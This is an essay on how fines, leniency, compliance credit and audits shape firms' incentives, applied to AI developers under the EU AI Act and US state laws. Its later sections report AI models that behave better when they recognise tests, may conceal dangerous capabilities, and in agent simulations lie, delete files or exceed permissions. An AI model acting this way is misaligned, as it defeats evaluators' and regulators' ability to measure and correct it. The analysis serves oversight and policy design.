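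In *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (2013), the economists Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo show that basing fines on revenue rather than on the profits from collusion distorts firms' behaviour. The cap on fines favours specialised companies and discourages firms from diversifying. Fines based on revenue also weigh more heavily on companies with thin margins. If two companies each have sales of €100 million and are fined €10 million, the fine is twice the profit of a company that earned €5 million, but a fifth of the profit of one that earned €50 million.

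Fines based on revenue can raise a cartel's price, because a higher price means fewer sales and often less revenue to fine. Suppose a product costs 20 to make and, at a price of p, buyers want 100 − p units. A cartel that faced no fine would charge 60. If it expects to lose 10% of its revenue in fines, its most profitable price is about 61. An expected fine of 10% of its profits would leave the price at 60.

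The AI Act uses turnover only to set the maximum fine, so this effect on prices should be weaker. But the maximum still doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, while one with a turnover of €1 billion and an equally dangerous model can be fined up to €30 million. For a developer that gives its model away and has little revenue, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, even if millions of people use the model.

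### Credit for compliance programmes

Many companies train their staff in antitrust law and search for suspicious pricing. Authorities disagree about whether a company should pay a smaller fine when such a programme fails to prevent a cartel.

The European Commission has long refused to treat a compliance programme as grounds for reducing a fine. In its view, a good programme already benefits the company by helping it avoid a breach or discover one early enough to apply for leniency. The United Kingdom's authority can reduce a fine by up to 10% for serious compliance efforts.

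American policy has moved towards giving companies credit for compliance programmes. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, an effective one takes three points off the score that determines the range of a company's fine. For a company with a score of 8, the range falls from 1.6–3.2 times a base amount to 1–2 times. The company loses this credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence. Until 2019 the Department of Justice's antitrust division did not consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to bring charges, but it now does.

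Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning supports credit in principle, because a company that gets nothing for monitoring may prefer not to monitor. But they thought the sentencing guidelines gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explains that under their proposal a company that did everything right would escape criminal liability but still pay civil penalties, so it would still have a reason to prevent offences.

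Credit is harder to justify if authorities cannot distinguish an effective programme from one that only produces training certificates. The AI Act raises a similar problem. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments that a developer made in a code of practice when it sets a fine for a general-purpose model. If the Commission gives credit without checking whether the developer kept those commitments, it will reward developers that make commitments and don't keep them.

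### When concealment pays

A developer that discovers its own breach must decide whether to admit it. Suppose its turnover is €10 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover for the breach and 1% for misleading the authority, and the authority always imposes the maximum. If the developer admits the breach, it pays €300 million. If it conceals the breach and the authority finds out, it pays €400 million, provided the authority can impose both fines. Concealment is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 300/400, or 75%.

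| Rule on misleading the authority | Fine after admission | Fine after discovered concealment | Concealment pays below | Concealment pays below, if admission halves the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine of up to 1% | €300 million | €400 million | 75% | 37.5% |
| Separate fine of up to 3% | €300 million | €600 million | 50% | 25% |
| Single ceiling of 3% for everything | €300 million | €300 million | 100% | 50% |

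A higher fine for misleading the authority helps, but it would have to be very large to make up for poor detection. If the authority discovered only one concealed breach in ten and gave no discount for admitting a breach, this separate fine would have to exceed 27% of turnover. Halving the fine for a developer that admits a breach does as much to encourage honesty as raising the maximum fine for misleading the authority from 1% to 5% of turnover.

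Article 101 sets a 3% ceiling for both failures but does not specify whether the Commission can add the two fines together. It also does not list self-reporting among the factors that determine a fine, whereas Article 99, which covers AI systems, directs national authorities to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. The Commission could still reduce a fine for self-reporting on grounds of proportionality, but a developer cannot count on this.

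Commercial losses make concealment more attractive. If news of the breach would cost the developer €200 million in lost business, admitting the breach costs €500 million, and being caught concealing it costs €600 million under the 1% rule. Concealment then has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below 83%.

### The option of not testing

A developer can also avoid finding out whether it has broken the rules. It can then truthfully tell the authority that it knows of no breach, so a heavy penalty for lying does not deter this and may even encourage the developer to test less.

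Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it is in breach, and a test that would settle the question costs €5 million. If the developer does not test, the authority has a 10% chance of discovering any breach, so the developer's expected fine is 40% × 10% × €300 million = €12 million. If it tests and admits any breach, its expected cost is €5 million + 40% × €300 million = €125 million. Halving the fine for admission would still leave an expected cost of €65 million.

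A duty to test can change the decision. Under the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks, omitting an important test can itself be a breach. With no discount for admission, the developer in the example will test if its chance of a separate €300 million fine for the omission exceeds about 38%. Here, penalising something checkable, the missing test report, may improve safety. But a developer could satisfy the duty with an easy test that is unlikely to find anything.

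The effect of incident-reporting duties depends on what happens to a developer after it reports. California and New York penalise developers for failing to report serious incidents, and a developer that monitors its model closely will have more incidents to report. If the only penalty is for failing to report, those extra incidents mean little more than paperwork, but if reports also lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, the developer has a reason to monitor less. This problem affects testing before release less, because a developer that finds a weakness early can often correct it before it harms anyone or breaks a rule.

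### Who should look for harms

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, analyse whether firms or regulators should investigate the harms of a new product. They cite OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks and later disbanded the team.

In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. More investigation makes successful development less likely. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market. It can then investigate, ban the product, or allow it in return for a fine, but it cannot impose a fine without proof of harm. The regulator cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits.

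If the regulator can learn about the harm cheaply, society does better when the firm concentrates on development rather than investigating. But disruptive technologies are often expensive for regulators to understand, which strengthens the case for the firm to investigate.

Fines alone give a firm little reason to look for and report its own failures. Suppose a product would earn 100, its harm would justify a fine of 60 but not a ban, and the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the harm.

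| What the regulator does if the harm remains unknown | Firm's profit if it reveals the harm | Firm's expected profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the product | 40 | 70 |
| Bans the product | 40 | 20 |

Under the first rule, evidence of harm only brings a fine, so the firm prefers not to know. Under the second, evidence can prevent a ban on the product. But if the fine were the full 100, the firm would earn nothing either way and would again have no reason to investigate.

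Figueroa and colleagues prove a broader version of this result. Any rules that lead the regulator to make the best decisions after launch also remove the firm's incentive to investigate beforehand. Rules that encourage investigation must therefore lead to some worse decisions later, such as banning a product that might have been safe or setting too low a fine for a harmful one. Such rules work only if the expected harm exceeds the product's benefit to consumers. Otherwise the regulator would not want to ban a product whose harm is unknown, so the firm would have nothing to gain from evidence.

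The Commission could provide this kind of pressure by using its power to keep an AI model off the market when the developer fails to investigate a serious risk. In the theoretical model, however, the firm cannot easily change its product, as with asbestos or lead paint. AI developers can retrain an AI model or restrict its use, which gives them an additional reason to look for faults. Everyone in the theoretical model also sees what the firm finds, but a real developer may be able to keep bad results to itself.

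### Why leniency may transfer poorly to AI

Leniency works against cartels because several companies know about the same offence and any of them can report the others. A developer that conceals a dangerous test result usually has no partner that could report it. It can wait without fearing that a competitor will confess first, so its decision depends mainly on how likely the authority is to find out. Its situation resembles the experiment without leniency, in which detection mattered more.

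Cartel members also know what they have agreed to do, whereas a developer may not know that its model is dangerous. Immunity for confessing gives the developer only a limited incentive to pay to find out.

Employees could report a firm's failures, as cartel partners report each other. Angelucci and Han model an authority that offers lower penalties to employees who report their own misconduct and to employers who report their employees. They find that the offer to employees can increase deterrence without more audits, even though it makes the offence more tempting. But an engineer who has seen a worrying test result has often done nothing wrong and so gains nothing from immunity. The engineer may also own company shares and lose money if the result becomes public.

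Outside evaluators, business customers and victims may also know about a failure, as Hugging Face did. If developers expect them to report what they see, concealment becomes less attractive because discovery is more likely. But outsiders cannot report a failure that appeared only in an internal test.

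## When audits and paperwork reduce harm, and when they do not

Many safety laws make firms keep records and admit inspectors, so that outsiders can learn about internal failures. These laws also penalise firms that lack the required plan, record or audit. Such penalties make people safer only if the checked item is related to the danger and somebody acts on what the check finds. Well-designed checks reduced harm in Californian workplaces and Gujarati factories. But at a Texas refinery, improvements in safety figures hid the neglect that preceded an explosion. A New York City law on hiring software led to few published audits and little enforcement.

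### Rules on technology, performance and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types of rule by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans its work, when it carries the work out, or when the results appear.

| Type of rule | What a meat plant might have to do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Install a particular refrigerator | Firms work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly |
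| Performance-based | Keep *Salmonella* below a set level | The regulator can measure results cheaply |
| Management-based | Identify its own hazards, then plan how to control them | Firms differ and results are hard to measure |

American meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore began requiring plants to find the points in their process where they could control contamination, set a limit for each, and record whether they kept to it.

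Frontier AI also seems to need management-based rules, because regulators cannot easily measure dangerous behaviour and developers change their methods quickly. The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks and California's requirement to publish a safety framework are both largely of this type.

Penalties have to apply at the right stage of the process. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that a planning study will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the firm will pay for it if it costs $50,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator will make the firm correct for $2 million, the expected value before the study's cost falls to minus $100,000. The firm will then carry out the study only if the expected penalty for not doing so exceeds $150,000.

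Penalising firms only for not having a plan can work if they will want to follow the plan once they have it. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to study how to use less, but not to act on their findings. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. If the precautions cost firms more than they save, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the usual case, the regulator must enforce both the planning and the precautions.

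American food regulators had difficulty evaluating plants' safety controls. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line it had chosen was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but few could judge whether a plant's hazard analysis was sound. In-depth reviews of 47 plants by the department in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete hazard analysis.

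Even so, the food seems to have become safer. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined rate of seven bacterial illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons do not rule out other causes. Massachusetts, for example, partly credited its planning law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such methods can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

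### Compliance as a legal defence

Plans and policies can also protect a firm in court, because American law often reduces liability for firms that had an "effective" compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues that firms can easily imitate the visible features of such a programme, and that judges can rarely tell afterwards whether it worked. A firm can then escape penalties without reducing misconduct, while honest firms have to buy the same programme in case an employee breaks the law.

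One of Krawiec's examples is workplace harassment. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some claims by showing, among other things, that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. Some lower courts then accepted a written policy and a complaints procedure as sufficient proof of reasonable care.

An invented example shows how credit of this kind can make prevention worse. A company faces a 10% chance of misconduct that would cost it $1 million in penalties. A cosmetic programme costs $10,000 and prevents nothing. An effective one costs $60,000 and reduces the chance to 2%. The table gives the company's expected total cost if courts halve the penalty for companies whose programmes earn credit.

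| Programme | No credit | Credit for any programme | Credit only for a working programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cosmetic | $110,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Working | $80,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The company chooses the working programme when courts give no credit for having a programme. If courts give credit for any programme, the company switches to the cosmetic one, and misconduct becomes five times as likely.

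The evidence that compliance programmes are cosmetic in practice is weaker than the theoretical argument. Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme that federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found that it deterred lawbreaking. One examined 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. In the most recent study, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. But this may not mean that the programmes failed, since a company may create one because inspectors have already caught it breaking the law, and its training records could make it easier to prove that a later violation was wilful.

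Krawiec concedes that most managers are probably sincere and that the evidence is mixed. Supporters of credit, who Krawiec says include Arlen and Kraakman, can reply that a company may stop looking for offences if it gets no reward for monitoring. The American hospitals that suffered fewer outside attacks after attesting to a security review also give some reason to doubt that such programmes are always for show. Krawiec's argument is most convincing against giving credit for a programme just because it exists.

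### Good injury figures at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City had to follow a management-based rule. Since 1992, the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required plants with highly hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit their own compliance every three years. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of it escaped through a stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

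An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker examined BP's five American refineries. According to its statement, quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, BP had emphasised personal safety and wrongly took falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe too. Rodriguez (2011) explains that process safety concerns chemical processing rather than staff behaviour. Gloves and handrails can lower injury rates by preventing cuts and falls, but they do not stop a tower from overflowing.

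Managers like to track injury rates because injuries happen often enough to show progress. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 2% annual chance of a major explosion. A safety campaign reduces the injuries to 14, while poor maintenance triples the chance of an explosion to 6%. The managers will see fewer injuries within a year. They still have a 54% chance of going ten years without an explosion, compared with 82% before, so a decade without one would be weak evidence about the state of their equipment.

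Rewards and budgets influenced BP managers' attention more than penalties did. Federal investigators found that the refinery's safety goals and rewards focused on personal injuries, and that staff ticked off procedures they had not followed. BP had also demanded a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999, although much of the equipment was in poor repair. In its summary of the panel's findings, the U.S. Department of Energy (2007) noted that BP did not hold its management accountable for process safety.

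Fines did little to offset these pressures. OSHA collected less than $80,000 from the refinery in the 20 years before the explosion. In 1992 it cited a similar open stack there as unsafe but dropped the citation in a settlement with Amoco, which then owned the refinery. After the explosion, BP agreed to pay OSHA about $21 million, a record at the time but only about 0.1% of the company's profit that year.

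The fines at Texas City were small, so the case is poor evidence that heavy fines for paperwork draw effort away from greater dangers. Cost-cutting explains the neglect more directly, and the low injury rate helped to hide it. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it took a drop in its chatbot's offensive answers as evidence that its agents would not attack other people's computers.

The Chemical Safety Board urged BP to adopt new safety indicators. For instance, a refinery could count failed alarms and towers filled above their limit. These events are more common than explosions and have some of the same causes, so managers can use them to spot problems before an explosion happens.

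### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, so researchers could measure their effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The study found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

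The figures do not suggest that employers discouraged workers from reporting injuries. If a group of firms had 100 injuries costing $1 million, the reductions would leave 91 injuries costing $740,000, and the average cost per injury would fall from $10,000 to about $8,100. Underreporting would probably raise the average, because workers are most likely to leave out minor injuries. This argument is not conclusive, because a few serious injuries can greatly affect total costs.

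The California results look better than those from Gujarat, where randomly assigned extra inspections hardly reduced pollution. One likely reason is that California drew its random sample from dangerous industries, so inspectors could find something worth correcting on more of their visits. Inspectors can also see many workplace hazards directly, such as an unguarded saw, and employers can often fix them cheaply.

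Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later trial, which covered a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The same three researchers found that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using better predictions to choose which workplaces to inspect.

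Both studies measured injuries, the kind of figure that misled BP. They are good evidence that inspections prevent common accidents, but they provide little evidence about explosions, which are too rare to appear in a comparison of a few hundred workplaces.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

Governments often rely on private auditors to check firms, and those auditors depend on the same firms for work. In Gujarat, polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

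The experiment covered 473 plants, of which the researchers randomly assigned about half to the new system. The others continued to hire their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
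- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant emitted. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Changing the audit system greatly increases the expected penalty without raising any fine. Out of 100 plants, 59 exceed the limit, and the old audits reveal seven of them, or 12%. If the new system prevents 80% of the 52 false reports, audits reveal about 49 of the 59, or 83%. If a polluter is fined 1,000 whenever an audit exposes it, its expected fine rises from 120 to 830. In practice the regulator did not punish every violation, so the real increase was probably smaller.

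Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction. This drop matters because honest reports alone could have left the air as dirty as before. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to respond because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show precisely how much each one contributed. A law that copied only the random assignment, for example, might achieve less. Somebody else could also check the auditors' readings by putting a probe in the same chimney, an advantage that auditors of AI systems lack.

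### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

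New York City's AI hiring law penalises employers for a missing audit, but it sets no minimum impact ratio and leaves the bias itself to other laws. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, so a year without the required audit could cost almost $550,000. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about fines would buy one if it thought the chance of paying that sum was more than about 4%.

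Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, but could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might be ignoring the law, might not use the kind of tool it regulates, or might have decided that the law does not cover its tool. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance."

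Employers have a lot of room to make that decision themselves. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives a tool's score 34% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 33% each, needs an audit. Moving one percentage point from the tool to the interview removes that requirement, although the tool affects applicants almost as much as before. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* confirms that employers can properly treat themselves as outside the law if human managers play the predominant role.

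This discretion also makes the published audits harder to interpret. Almost all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to reclassify their tools or leave their audits unpublished.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. An applicant who receives no notice may never learn that software rejected them, so the worst offenders may attract the fewest complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

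The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. If all 17 were real violations, the agency had noticed about 6% of them, even though the documents were public. Both reviews provided little evidence about employers that had published nothing.

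The agency said in response that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. By November 2026, it had a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. By then, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools in preparation for stricter enforcement.

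### Where an audit can fail

Audits prevent harm only if they cover the right firms, the auditor finds the fault, the auditor reports it honestly, and somebody makes the firm correct it. If each of these four steps happens 80% of the time, audits get about 41% of faults corrected. But if only one firm in ten is audited, even perfect auditors cannot get more than 10% corrected.

Reforms therefore help most when they address the weakest step. In Gujarat, auditors visited the plants but lied about them, so changing who chose and paid them made a large difference. The same reform would achieve less in New York as long as employers can decide they don't need an audit. The city first needs a list of who uses which tools, or a definition of coverage that an outsider can check. At Texas City, earlier audits and surveys had already identified serious safety problems, but BP's managers responded too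 slowly. Better auditors would not have helped unless somebody had forced BP to pay for repairs.

A heavier fine for a missing audit mainly leads more firms to commission one. It does little to improve the quality of the audit, and it may make firms more eager to find a lenient auditor. To make audits more reliable and get faults fixed, an authority can repeat some of the measurements, stop firms from choosing their own auditors, and penalise firms that leave known faults uncorrected.

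Even an audit that finds a fault and gets it corrected prevents little harm if that fault contributes little to the danger. A guard on a saw prevents the injury the inspector is concerned about, but an accurate register of training data may do little by itself to prevent harmful model behaviour.

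## Are AI developers neglecting model behaviour?

Several of the largest AI developers disclose less about their training data than about their models' risks, and by January 2026 no major provider had published the training summary that the AI Act requires. If heavy penalties for data failures had drawn developers away from work on dangerous behaviour, their data disclosures should be better than their safety work. Developers do perform badly on the most dangerous behaviour, such as a model escaping human control, but competition and technical difficulty explain this at least as well as fines do.

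### What testers can check

A regulator can fine a developer for a model's behaviour only if somebody can measure that behaviour. Capability tests measure whether a model can do things such as break into a computer. A dangerous capability calls for stronger safeguards, but it is not misconduct in itself. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, because a model with poor instructions or tools may look harmless. In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, reports that no developer had run such a trial on its flagship model under review.

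Simulations come closer to measuring behaviour. Testers ask a model for help with a pretend crime, or give an agent a task in an artificial office and record whether it lies, deletes files or exceeds its permissions. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Models whose weights anyone can download did worst. When the differences are that large, a regulator could identify the worst models without precise measurements.

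Incident records concern real events, but they are incomplete. OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a rise in reported incidents, which could reflect worse models, wider use or better reporting. Outsiders also rarely know how many tasks the models performed, and ten incidents in a million tasks are much more worrying than ten in a billion. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the American government's AI task force has told an official to set up incident-reporting mechanisms.

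Outside evaluators could verify developers' own results, but the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers, which gives the testers a reason to please the companies, just as the factory auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please their clients. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The attack on Hugging Face happened before the models involved were released, so tests that finish just before release can come too late.

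### How wrong a test can be

If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. (By a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of failure-free tests.) At that rate, a model that customers use for ten million tasks a day would fail about 30,000 times a day.

Chance can also lead a regulator to fine the wrong developer. Suppose a law lets a model fail in at most 1% of tasks, and the regulator fines any developer whose model exceeds that rate in a test. One model has a true failure rate of 0.8% and complies, while another has a rate of 1.5% and does not. The last column shows how much of the incentive to obey remains after wrongful fines and acquittals.

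| Tasks in the test | Compliant model fails | Unsafe model passes | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21% | 24% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 5% | Under 1% | About 95% |

Repeated software tests are cheap, so a regulator could often run 5,000 tasks. But to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

More runs do not help if the developer has trained its model on the test. This can happen by accident when the training data includes web pages that contain the test questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 developers adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported. A good score could therefore reflect either safe behaviour or training on the test.

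Some models also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, the measured rate will be 1.2%, less than a third of the true rate. A larger test would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that advanced systems might also conceal dangerous capabilities.

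A regulator can still fairly fine a developer for a failure that anyone can reproduce, such as a model that readily makes sexual images of real people. It can also fine a developer for skipping a required test or refusing access to its model. But a fine based on the measured rate of rare misconduct would often penalise the wrong company.

### Disclosure of data and of risks

Wan and colleagues make the most direct comparison between data and behaviour. They scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had disclosed. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because some questions were stricter and others were new.

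The table adds up their scores on 17 questions about how developers acquired their training data and what it contains, and on 10 questions about a model's risks and the safeguards against them.

| Developer | Data questions met (of 17) | Risk and safeguard questions met (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 6 |
| Writer | 9 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 |
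| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 0 |
| Amazon | 2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 7 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| All developers | 26% | 35% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers with the most capable models, both scored 70% on questions about risks and safeguards but only 6% and 18%, respectively, on questions about data. Meta and Alibaba did better on data than on risks and safeguards, but scored poorly on both. Overall, six developers did better on risks and safeguards, five on data, and two scored nothing on either. This is not the pattern one would expect if fines were steering the whole industry towards data paperwork.

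However, disclosure is a poor measure of safety work. Developers answered 67% of the questions about how they want their models to behave, but only 43% of those about monitoring after release. Monitoring takes more work than publishing a policy. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

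What developers disclose is also a poor measure of how much they work on their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although news reports describe licensing deals by several developers. Some companies are evidently spending money on data that their public documents do not mention.

### Why data penalties can lead to silence

Copyright law can lead AI developers to disclose less about their training data, whereas critics of AI fines expect heavy data penalties to produce more paperwork. A detailed list of sources may help authors prove that a developer unlawfully copied their books. Wan and colleagues cite copyright litigation as a reason for developers' secrecy about their data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* similarly argues that a vague disclosure is easier to defend than a specific one.

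Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion copied 100,000 pirated books and would have to pay $300 million if their authors found out. If publishing an honest summary of its training data raised the chance of their finding out by ten percentage points, the summary would cost the developer $30 million on average. The fine for publishing no summary is at most €60 million. Treating dollars and euros as equal, the developer would publish only if it thought the chance of the full fine was at least 50%. The penalty for copying therefore discourages the disclosure that the fine is meant to enforce, and neither penalty affects how the model behaves.

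The low data scores suggest that developers are not publishing a lot of paperwork about their data, but they don't prove that developers neglect it. A company that fears lawsuits may spend heavily on lawyers, licences and private records. If that money came out of the safety budget, the hypothesis could still be right, and the transparency scores would not show it.

### A data duty before the fines began

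The duty to publish a summary of training content shows what developers did when a rule was easy to check but carried no immediate penalty. The duty applied to new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission supplied a six-page form for the summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many had released updated models.

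Some of the missing summaries may not have been breaches, because the models may have counted as older ones. But if developers gave priority to whatever an auditor could check, a six-page form should have been among the first things they completed. The AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2026, so the expected penalty was close to zero, and the missing summaries fit deterrence theory. When the power to fine took effect, the Commission was still writing to companies that had not published a summary.

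Developers can also publish summaries that are of little use. Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 checks of whether a summary is clear, complete and practical for people such as authors who want to enforce their rights. A regulator that only checked whether a summary was on the developer's website would miss most of the faults these checks are meant to find, and fines based on that test would encourage developers to publish a summary without making it useful.

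California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AlgeriaTech, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filed documents that varied in detail, while xAI sued over the law. The three that filed are among the largest developers, and they did so while their European summaries were still missing. Nothing suggests that the filings took enough staff time to affect safety testing.

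### Grades for safety work

The Future of Life Institute graded developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The averages below are based on the letter grades for each area, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

| Area | Highest grade | Average for nine developers |
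|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B− | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 0.4 |

All nine developers did better at sharing information than at existential safety, a pattern that resembles the neglect critics describe. Information sharing includes publishing a model's standing instructions, signing voluntary codes and reporting incidents. Existential safety covers plans, research and controls for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

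But fines are an unlikely cause, because most of the information sharing was voluntary. No indicator measures how developers document training data, so we cannot tell from the index whether they favour data over behaviour. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and a D for an existential safety plan may not represent the same amount of work as a D for a safety framework.

Developers may favour visible work even when nobody fines them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies kept their voluntary promises best on measures such as watermarking AI output so that others can identify it, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Outsiders can often check for a watermark, but they cannot inspect a company's internal security.

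Some of that difference may be due to secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised to protect their model weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In their own index a year later, 8 of 13 developers disclosed such measures, partly because the researchers had asked, so some of the protection may have existed before it was disclosed.

### Longer frameworks and weaker promises

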